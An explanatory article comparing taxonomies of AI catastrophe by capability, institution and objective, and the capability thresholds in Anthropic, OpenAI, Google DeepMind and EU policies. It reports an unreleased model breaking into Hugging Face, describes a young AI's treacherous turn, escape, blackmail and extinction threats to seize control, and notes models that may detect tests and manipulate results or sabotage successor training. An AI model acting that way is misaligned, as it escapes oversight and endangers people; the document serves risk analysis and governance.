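# Taxonomies of AI catastrophe by capability level, institutional setting and objective

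## What these taxonomies sort, and why the sorting matters

A taxonomy of AI catastrophe sorts the ways in which advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on the scale of a civilisation. Such taxonomies belong to a large, wider literature on AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a review of 74 frameworks that together document 1,725 risks. Taxonomies of catastrophe mostly use one of three axes: what AI systems can do; who builds, uses or governs them; or what goals are being pursued. The choice of axis has practical consequences because the same course of events gets a different label on each, and each label comes with different advice about prevention.

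### One scenario under several labels

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems could come to run an economy that slowly stops serving people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so firms today mostly sell to people and mostly pay people. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose out to firms that don't. Wages then fall, and household demand falls with them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to look after its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labour.

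The story has two possible endings, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative and absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the second, they cannot meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a version of the second ending in which humanoid robots spread from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. In that scenario, solar panels then replace crops in region after region because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

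In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sort dangers by the power of the AI and the source of the harmful action. They place an "ascending non-human economy" near the bottom of the power scale, among AI systems with limited skills. They use power as an axis because dangers from less powerful AI would come sooner and leave less time to prepare. They also expect that methods for controlling a superintelligent system would probably not work on limited ones. The placement of the non-human economy is open to dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues have in mind AI that competes with people at nearly all mental work. Turchin and Denkenberger list a similar scenario, "robots replace humans", one level higher.

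In a taxonomy sorted by institution, the same economy counts as a failure of accountability. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks partly by whether a unified group is accountable for the technology. No such group exists here, so the case falls under "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and an institution to monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and check that humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. The earlier *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) labels the scenario "economic displacement of humans" and proposes a different remedy, coordination mechanisms that keep people economically relevant. It also places the scenario in a second category, uncoordinated development, because no single human decision-maker is responsible for the machine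 economy.

Sorting by objective splits the case again. If companies train their systems to pursue something like profit and market share, as in Critch and Russell's "Production Web" story, the fault lies in the training objective, and the obvious remedy is a better one. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because the drift can result from many locally sensible decisions even when every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. They call for work on measuring human influence, limiting how much of it AI systems accumulate, strengthening people's control over institutions and aligning the system as a whole. Critch and Tsimerman sort by whether anyone intends to kill, and they classify the story as "unintentional omnicide" because nobody does. They deliberately propose no remedy, since any remedy raises the political question of who should hold the power to prevent such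 outcomes.

These labels are compatible, but a government that used only one could misdirect its spending. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it could fund excellent research on training objectives and people could still gradually lose control of the economy.

### The axes and the basic terms

Capability level means what an AI system can do. It ranges from narrow AI, which is skilled in a single domain, to superintelligence, which outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) credits this definition of superintelligence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest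 that narrow AI used by a nuclear superpower's secret service might be enough to provide one.

Institutional setting covers the companies, states, militaries, markets and rules in which people build, use and govern AI. A world with one dominant AI system or project is unipolar, and a world with several of comparable power is multipolar. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors when no single actor is at fault, as in the AI-run economy.

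Objective means the goal pursued by an AI system or by the people using it. Misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with AI. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or all of humanity. A system aligned with a tyrant could therefore still harm other people. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It is outer misalignment if the training objective rewards the wrong thing, and inner misalignment if the system learns a goal other than the training objective.

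In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because he did not find it useful. He acknowledged that all the other speakers at the event accepted it. The AI-run economy gives his view some support, because nobody in it needs to misuse anything and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, no single system needs to be misaligned.

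A few terms for how events unfold recur on every axis. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. A warning shot is a smaller accident that reveals a danger before the catastrophe. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can avert the catastrophe. The worst outcome, existential catastrophe, is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

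### Taxonomies, threat models and scenario sets

People who build taxonomies try to cover every possibility. Critch and Russell took their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and repeatedly split it by conditions that together cover every case. Their tree consists of yes-or-no questions, so any harm to society from AI must fall on some branch. Critch and Tsimerman also prevent overlap by putting each scenario in the first category it matches. Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can be exhaustive and still worthless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They hold that a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

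A threat model follows a single path to harm, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Threat Models (AI)* page describes as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The page adds a stricter standard from the researcher Rohin Shah, who asks for an explanation of both how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and how that leads to existential catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because "threat" implies that someone is making one, which is not true of some AI risks. Chin instead divides each "risk pathway" into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For the AI-run economy, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy.

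Spelling out a scenario's steps gives critics something specific to challenge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume technological progress in AI will continue without interruption. Readers could not have guessed from the label "diffusion of responsibility" alone that the scenario depended on this assumption.

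A scenario set is a small sample of possible futures and is not meant to be complete. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the British government first developed in 2023. It contains five futures, chosen to be plausible and to stretch the imagination, and officials can test their assumptions and policies against them. The Centre for Future Generations places its scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, and acknowledges that the placement is approximate. Its first scenario is a plateau in which a shortage of data limits progress. A policy that holds up in every scenario of a set has passed a real test, but it has not been tested against catastrophes that nobody thought to include.

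### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Before sorting anything, an author has to decide how bad an outcome must be to get onto the list. The published thresholds differ enormously. The lowest one here is a legal definition, from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which imposes duties on developers of the most advanced models. Set against the two endings of the AI-run economy, the definitions part company:

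| Source | Threshold | People comfortable but powerless | People starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Out | Out, for want of a single incident |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | In, as intangible harm | In |
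| Chin | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political global order | Probably in | In |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human extinction or the end of civilisation | Out | In, if civilisation ends |
| Critch and Tsimerman | All or almost all humans killed | Out | In |

Kulveit and colleagues would count both endings as existential catastrophes, because humanity permanently loses the power to direct its own future in both. Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly exclude damage to humanity's potential that falls short of extinction or collapse.

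The California threshold, measured in deaths, is 20,000 times lower than Saeri and colleagues', but the slow economic drift fails to meet it at any size. This is because the harm must arise from "a single incident", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the kinds of incident the legislators had in mind: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. A company could fully comply with a law built on this definition while contributing to the harms Kulveit and colleagues fear.

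Critch and Tsimerman also select for suddenness, leaving out extinction through falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. Turchin and Denkenberger, whose threshold is nearly as high, include such a slow decline, in which AI-made entertainment and drugs draw people away from family life.

When a threshold covers several kinds of harm, it is hard to make the levels for each kind equivalent. Saeri and colleagues' figures equate one death with $100,000 of losses, whereas California's equate one casualty with $20 million, so a financial shock reaches the Saeri threshold far more easily than a deadly accident does. Saeri and colleagues concede that their levels may not match, and that lasting authoritarian rule over the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

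Moving the threshold can also change which distinctions seem worth drawing. Critch and Russell covered any harm to society at large, including the harm from an email assistant that teaches its users to distrust each other. Four of their six types involve no intent to harm. Critch and Tsimerman later counted only the death of nearly everyone, and used one category for unintended cases and four for intended ones, divided by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI systems mean to kill. The higher threshold is probably not the only reason for the difference, but a case like the email assistant would be hard to include under it.

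### What a taxonomy can do for prevention

Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and containment limits it once it has started. The "flash crash" of 2010 shows the difference on a small scale. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody prevented it, but people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell class both the crash and the AI-run economy as diffusion of responsibility. They warn that reversing the damage may not always be possible once AI is more powerful and pervasive.

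Chin also distinguishes between upstream measures, which act on the AI system, and downstream measures, which act later on the path to harm. For an engineered pandemic, upstream measures limit what biological design tools can do, while downstream measures make an outbreak less likely or less severe. Downstream work therefore includes some prevention as well as containment. Chin thinks little can be done upstream about the AI-run economy, because the hazard is general capability, which customers want. Most of the work there is managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

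A good taxonomy also reveals scenarios that people had overlooked. Turchin and Denkenberger found that debate clustered around unemployment at the low end of AI capability and an all-powerful machine at the high end. By filling in the levels between and beyond these, they identified other dangers, including computer viruses equipped with narrow AI, systems that have just begun to improve themselves and must fight to survive, and a ruling AI that halts while everything depends on it. Critch and Russell found a gap in an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which assumed that an AI system's creators share one intention. That shared intention may not exist when many companies build many systems.

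Sorting also helps to show who must act. For Turchin and Denkenberger, planners can use the source of the harmful action to decide whether to aim at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. They observe that most accidents combine errors at several levels but have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. This advice is sound for a self-driving car crash but fails for the AI-run economy, which has no main contributor. For harms that arise from the interaction of many agents, they therefore recommend measures that affect all of society.

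Sorting risks into categories does not show how likely they are. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the likelihood of each risk to future work, and Chin assigns none. The number of entries doesn't indicate likelihood either, because an author can double it by dividing each category in two. Turchin and Denkenberger's count of several dozen scenarios is a good reason to doubt that one solution will cover them all, but it doesn't make catastrophe likely. Saeri and colleagues do give probabilities for 24 categories of risk, which they got by asking 272 experts. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to their definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line they use for comparison. Readers can't add these probabilities to get a total, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make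 a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

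## Sorting by what the systems can do

The basic case for sorting scenarios by capability level is that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe by means it does not have. Developers can also test many abilities before a system has hurt anyone, whereas the goals of the system or its users are much harder to inspect. A single ability can serve very different ends. A system that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts on goals of its own. A safeguard tied to that ability covers both cases, so nobody has to guess which will happen.

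Turchin and Denkenberger combined their two axes, power and the source of the harmful action, into a grid. They hold that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of power.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's grid

The rows of the grid are three ages of AI. Narrow AI includes the game-playing and driving systems of the late 2010s, along with robots with some command of language, which Turchin and Denkenberger thought could appear as early as 2024. Young AI is more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent, and it is already improving itself. It may start as "seed AI", which improves itself with its makers' help, and then rebel against them in a "treacherous turn". After that it is "jailed" until it escapes, and "hidden" while it is loose on the internet but still too weak to take over the Earth. Mature AI begins with a singleton, one system that rules the world, and may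 later spread through the galaxy.

The columns show whose agency causes the harm. Human agency covers mistakes, deliberate terror and people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for private gain, such as company owners who put profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger put "rationally" in quotation marks because these people ignore how many others are taking the same gamble. The AI's own agency covers its bugs and any goals that conflict with human values. Another group of columns covers bad relationships between humans and AI, in which the AI misreads what people want or faithfully serves malevolent people. The remaining columns cover interactions among many agents and cases with no agency, including disasters that happen because no AI existed to prevent them. The table below gives one of their examples for each region.

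| | Human agency | The AI's agency | AI and humans together | Many agents | No agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A robot army receives a wrong command | Ransomware improves itself | (none) | An automated economy no longer needs people | AI helps create a super-addictive drug |
| Young AI | (none) | A confined AI stages a disaster in order to escape | An AI builds a doomsday weapon for blackmail | Robots replace humans | Simulations without consciousness replace people |
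| Mature AI | (none) | An AI turns everything into paperclips | An AI told to maximise happiness fills the universe with smiley faces | Two AIs fight a cold war | An "ignorant" AI rules the world |

The cells for direct human agency are blank in every row except the narrow one. This fits the view that AI gradually becomes an agent itself. The narrow row also has no example of an AI whose goals are badly matched to its makers', since narrow systems mostly depend on people.

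The most original entries in the narrow row concern malicious software that uses some AI. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a virus confined to one kind of target could cause extinction. To do that, a virus would have to reach almost all computerised systems or strike together with many others, and its makers would have to aim for maximum damage. If such viruses improve gradually, antivirus companies may keep up and people can switch off the most vulnerable systems, but a sudden breakthrough would leave no time for either.

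A scenario's row indicates roughly how long people have to prepare, and its column indicates whom to restrain. The narrow row includes an army of robots that attacks because of a wrong command and a swarm of killer drones released by terrorists. The two may need equally capable machines, but better command procedures would help only against the first. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the overall danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power.

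### Why young systems would behave alike

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a young AI that is not yet superintelligent, so its means are limited. It also cannot wait, because its owners may switch it off and rival systems may overtake it. Whatever its final goal, it first has to survive, gather resources and hold off competitors. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals because they help achieve almost any final goal. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a system built to make paperclips, one built to maximise smiles and a truly benevolent one would all behave in almost the same way at first.

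The benevolent system might choose a gentler route to power, but only if that did not risk its final success. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a benevolent system that adds up everyone's welfare might even threaten humanity with extinction to gain control. If it expected enough good from winning, it could consider the threat worthwhile even if it had to carry out the threat in 99% of cases.

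A young system acting in haste would also probably have to rely on cruder methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, whereas a system that could build its own advanced technology could probably take over without killing anyone. On this account, the danger to human life does not rise steadily with capability, and systems in the middle of the scale may be deadlier than those at the top.

If the argument is right, sorting by objective is of little use at this stage. An observer could not tell the paperclip-maker from the smile-maximiser in their first weeks, even though they fail for different reasons and the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to design a better goal. Good final goals would also not be enough to make a young system safe.

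Turchin and Denkenberger weaken their own case, however, by arguing that an AI that collaborates with its owners has an advantage over one that rebels, because it doesn't use resources on hiding and fighting. A collaborating system would look quite different from a fugitive one, at least until it changed sides at a late stage, which they still think possible. Their case is also strongest for large, lasting goals, because a system whose only goal is to finish today's task has much less reason to race for power.

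### The grid and the AI of late 2026

Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The respondents gave even odds that AI would reach human level by 2061, and about 10% expected it as early as 2023. The grid puts the singleton at 2100. The middle of that range now looks far too late. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

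Turchin and Denkenberger did not claim to predict exact dates, so the order of their stages is a fairer test, and it has held up poorly. They expected superhuman skill at finding software flaws to come from narrow AI, but in September 2026 it came from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and work out new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems. Such a system doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it has the dangerous skill of the narrow row and much of the breadth of the young row but hasn't rebelled or taken over anything.

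Escape has also come earlier than it does in the grid. There, an AI breaks out of confinement only after it has begun to improve itself and turned on its makers, and the escape is one of the last steps before a takeover. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2026 an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape served as a warning shot, and OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its controls.

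Self-improvement has turned out to be a matter of degree, though the grid treats it as a line that one system crosses. Such a line is hard to draw, as Anthropic's attempt in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. Anthropic will consider the line crossed if either its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

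Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers train with three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow by 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count, because it does not necessarily double progress. In July 2026 Anthropic also ruled out a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

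In the grid's baseline, a single AI crosses this line first and leaves all others behind. Turchin and Denkenberger borrowed this scenario from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but their own calculation counts against it. They guessed that about 100 teams were working towards general AI and that all would succeed within two years of one another. If the successes were evenly spaced, there would be one about every seven days, which might be too short a gap for the leader to secure lasting dominance. This estimate is fragile because the average gap across 100 teams is a poor guide to the gap between the best two. But their conclusion that several systems may take off together fits 2026 better than their baseline does.

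Anthropic's policy now assumes that several companies are developing advanced models at once. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The 2026 version treats being clearly in the lead as one of several possible situations, with its own commitments. A single project could still pull ahead later, once AI does most of the research, so the baseline may describe how the race ends even though it describes the present badly.

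### How much capability a catastrophe needs

Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that an AI could be a catastrophic danger without being able to defeat all of humanity, contrary to what much of the older literature assumed. Below a decisive strategic advantage he placed a major strategic advantage, which is enough to do catastrophic damage to human society, measured as about ten million deaths. An AI could cause that much damage and still lose the conflict that followed.

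Under Sotala's distinction, the level of capability that matters depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. An analyst who counts only extinction will look mainly at the most capable systems, while one who counts ten million deaths also has to consider much less capable systems that excel in one crucial field, such as biological or cyber warfare, and are unremarkable elsewhere. Sotala thought such abilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

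His scenarios are "disjunctive" because any one of several routes would be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI might gain power through a sudden jump in its own abilities, or gradually, as people hand more decisions to it. It might escape from confinement, or its owners might release it because they expect to profit. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. This calculation is only an illustration, since real routes are rarely independent, and each may require a long chain of steps that all have to succeed, which makes it less likely.

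Turchin and Denkenberger, citing earlier work by Sotala, accept that an AI might gain a decisive advantage without extensive self-improvement. They add that this advantage would be much smaller than a superintelligence's. Using it might require fighting a physical war or developing dangerous weapons, and the AI would be the ultimate weapon for whoever owned it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) consider even less capable systems. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, they argue that AI can help bring about an existential catastrophe without general intelligence and without attacking anyone. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which may not threaten humanity's future directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave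 humanity's future intact but could push the countries involved into using nuclear or biological weapons.

Their examples concern shifts of power. If governments believe they are in an AI arms race, they have less reason to coordinate and more reason to skip safety precautions, and the chance of armed conflict may rise. Technology companies can also resist the states that try to regulate them. When the Australian government proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

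Their evidence is uneven. They note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in a year, which would place it 54th in a ranking of countries by GDP. This comparison overstates its size, because revenue includes the value of what a company buys from others and GDP does not. More importantly, they set out plausible chains of cause and effect without estimating how much each adds to existential risk. They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce such risks, so AI's net effect could be to raise or lower them.

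Even so, they expose a limit of the capability axis. A system's capabilities determine which harms it can cause directly or with the help of someone who misuses it, but they are a much worse guide to harms that come about through governments, markets and armies. An image-recognition system couldn't start a nuclear war by itself, but it might change what two nuclear powers fear about each other.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

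Leading AI developers put capability sorting into practice by testing their models against thresholds that they set in advance.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A second covers new chemical or biological weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing such weapons now requires, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The other two cover automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

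The threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as capability. It applies to systems that can act on their own and deceive people to a moderate degree, but only if people also rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside a government but not in a chat window, which is why Anthropic labels its list "capability or usage" thresholds. The worry is sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by a model that influences how its successor is trained.

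When a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic is committed to a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include software that screens the model's inputs and outputs, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic will extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting attacks early. If a model crosses the threshold for automated research, the company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development and to publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

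According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now commits to delays only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, though it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

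OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each dangerous capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. OpenAI will not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

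Astra was the first real test of the Critical level, the highest in the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model meets the cybersecurity threshold for this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". On August 7, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it slowed the model's development while it added safeguards. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold, and released the model two days later with stronger protections.

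The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattack and for AI research, and adds one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm can reasonably be expected. When a model reaches any of the levels, Google DeepMind tightens security and reviews the case for safety before release. Its approach to models that might reason their way around human control is more exploratory.

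### The European list and the missing thresholds

The European Union's AI Act gives capability sorting a legal role by placing extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation is a crude measure of capability, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less of it. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and set risk tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do.

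The companies have begun to fit their own schemes to the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match the European code and California's law on frontier AI. It uses "systemic risks" for both the European category and California's catastrophic risks, although the two laws define them differently. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

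The lists overlap less than one might expect. The OpenAI entries in the table below refer to the company's April 2025 framework, which it began to rewrite in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code's four risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
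| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate risk |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Under research | Exploratory | Yes |
| Arms races, mass surveillance, an AI-run economy | No | No | No | No |

Companies with similar technology disagree about which abilities deserve a formal threshold. OpenAI treated Astra's cyber skills as its first Critical capability, but the same skills alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. A company can still have safeguards against a risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies, and Anthropic reserves its framework for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

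The last row of the table has a different explanation. Each threshold applies to a single model, which developers can test against it, but no such test would reveal an arms race or the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In Turchin and Denkenberger's terms, the company frameworks cover human terror and the AI's own agency fairly well but barely cover "many agents".

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to filling this gap. Anthropic chose the threshold partly because rapid progress in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself could upset the global balance of power. For models at this level, it recommends that every developer put controls on its own staff, including the chief executive. This is one of the few places where a company treats its own leaders as a possible source of catastrophe. However, Anthropic has not committed to following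 the recommendation unless other developers do.

### Disputed thresholds and late detection

Critics object that companies define the thresholds and also assess their own models against them. The Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest. But it complains that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so no outsider can tell whether another company's model has reached the same point. It wants a public registry of the systems that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evidence for each classification.

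Capability thresholds can change a lot, as Anthropic's have. Its first policy would have tightened safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, having concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 protections. It has revised its threshold for automated research several times since then, including twice in 2026 after the general rewrite in February. Some of the changes came as its models were getting close to the threshold. The company may have been correcting early guesses, or it may have been moving a limit it was about to reach. The published changes fit both explanations, which is a good reason to want an outside judge.

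Detection can also come too late. OpenAI had monitoring tools but did not run them on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters. Constantin calls this the awkward part of the story. It is a serious problem for sorting by capability, because if safeguards depend on a model's measured ability, a model whose ability is underestimated will not get the safeguards it needs.

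Tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Newer models pose a harder problem, since Anthropic expects they may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate the results.

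The developers' main reply is that they no longer wait for proof. OpenAI began to restrict Astra when it could not rule out a Critical capability, more than three weeks before it was sure. In June 2025, it had also strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Anthropic faced similar doubts about automated research and promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

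The second part of their reply concerns Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI retested its safeguards after the event and believes that those on its released products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the safeguards were adequate, but the critics' point is still supported, because OpenAI left them off after misjudging capability. The company has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its more capable models. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

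Acting early also has drawbacks for other people. OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra's cyber tools will stop some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. Sorting systems by capability doesn't show who should get access, because attackers and defenders want the same ability.

The time gained for preparation was also short. In Astra's case, 27 days passed between OpenAI's public warning and the model's release. That was long enough for one company to improve its defences, but probably not for every hospital, bank and power company to do so.

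OpenAI has since moved part of its safety work away from thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet make one as rigorous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. A model that turns out to be more capable than expected would therefore at least start in a sandbox.

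## Sorting by who acts and who is accountable

Some analysts sort catastrophes by institution because the same system can be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another, depending on how fast people choose to build it, which safeguards they pay for and whom they serve. A sandbox, for example, protects people only if the developer uses it. Better capability tests might have persuaded OpenAI to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, but the company would still have had to decide to do so.

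Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give an example from nuclear weapons in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. If he was right, the locks could have worked perfectly without protecting anyone.

### What accident and misuse leave out

By 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In an accident, a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. People worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology and proposed restricting access, while people worried about accidents asked engineers to make systems more reliable and easier to understand.

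Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the categories of misuse and accident draw attention to the last step before the harm, which is a person misusing the technology or a system failing. The chain of causes is often much longer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions.

Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Its interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so they would have fit neither older category. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

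AI could change incentives in a similar way. A nuclear power deters attack by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This could start a war even if neither side used autonomous weapons.

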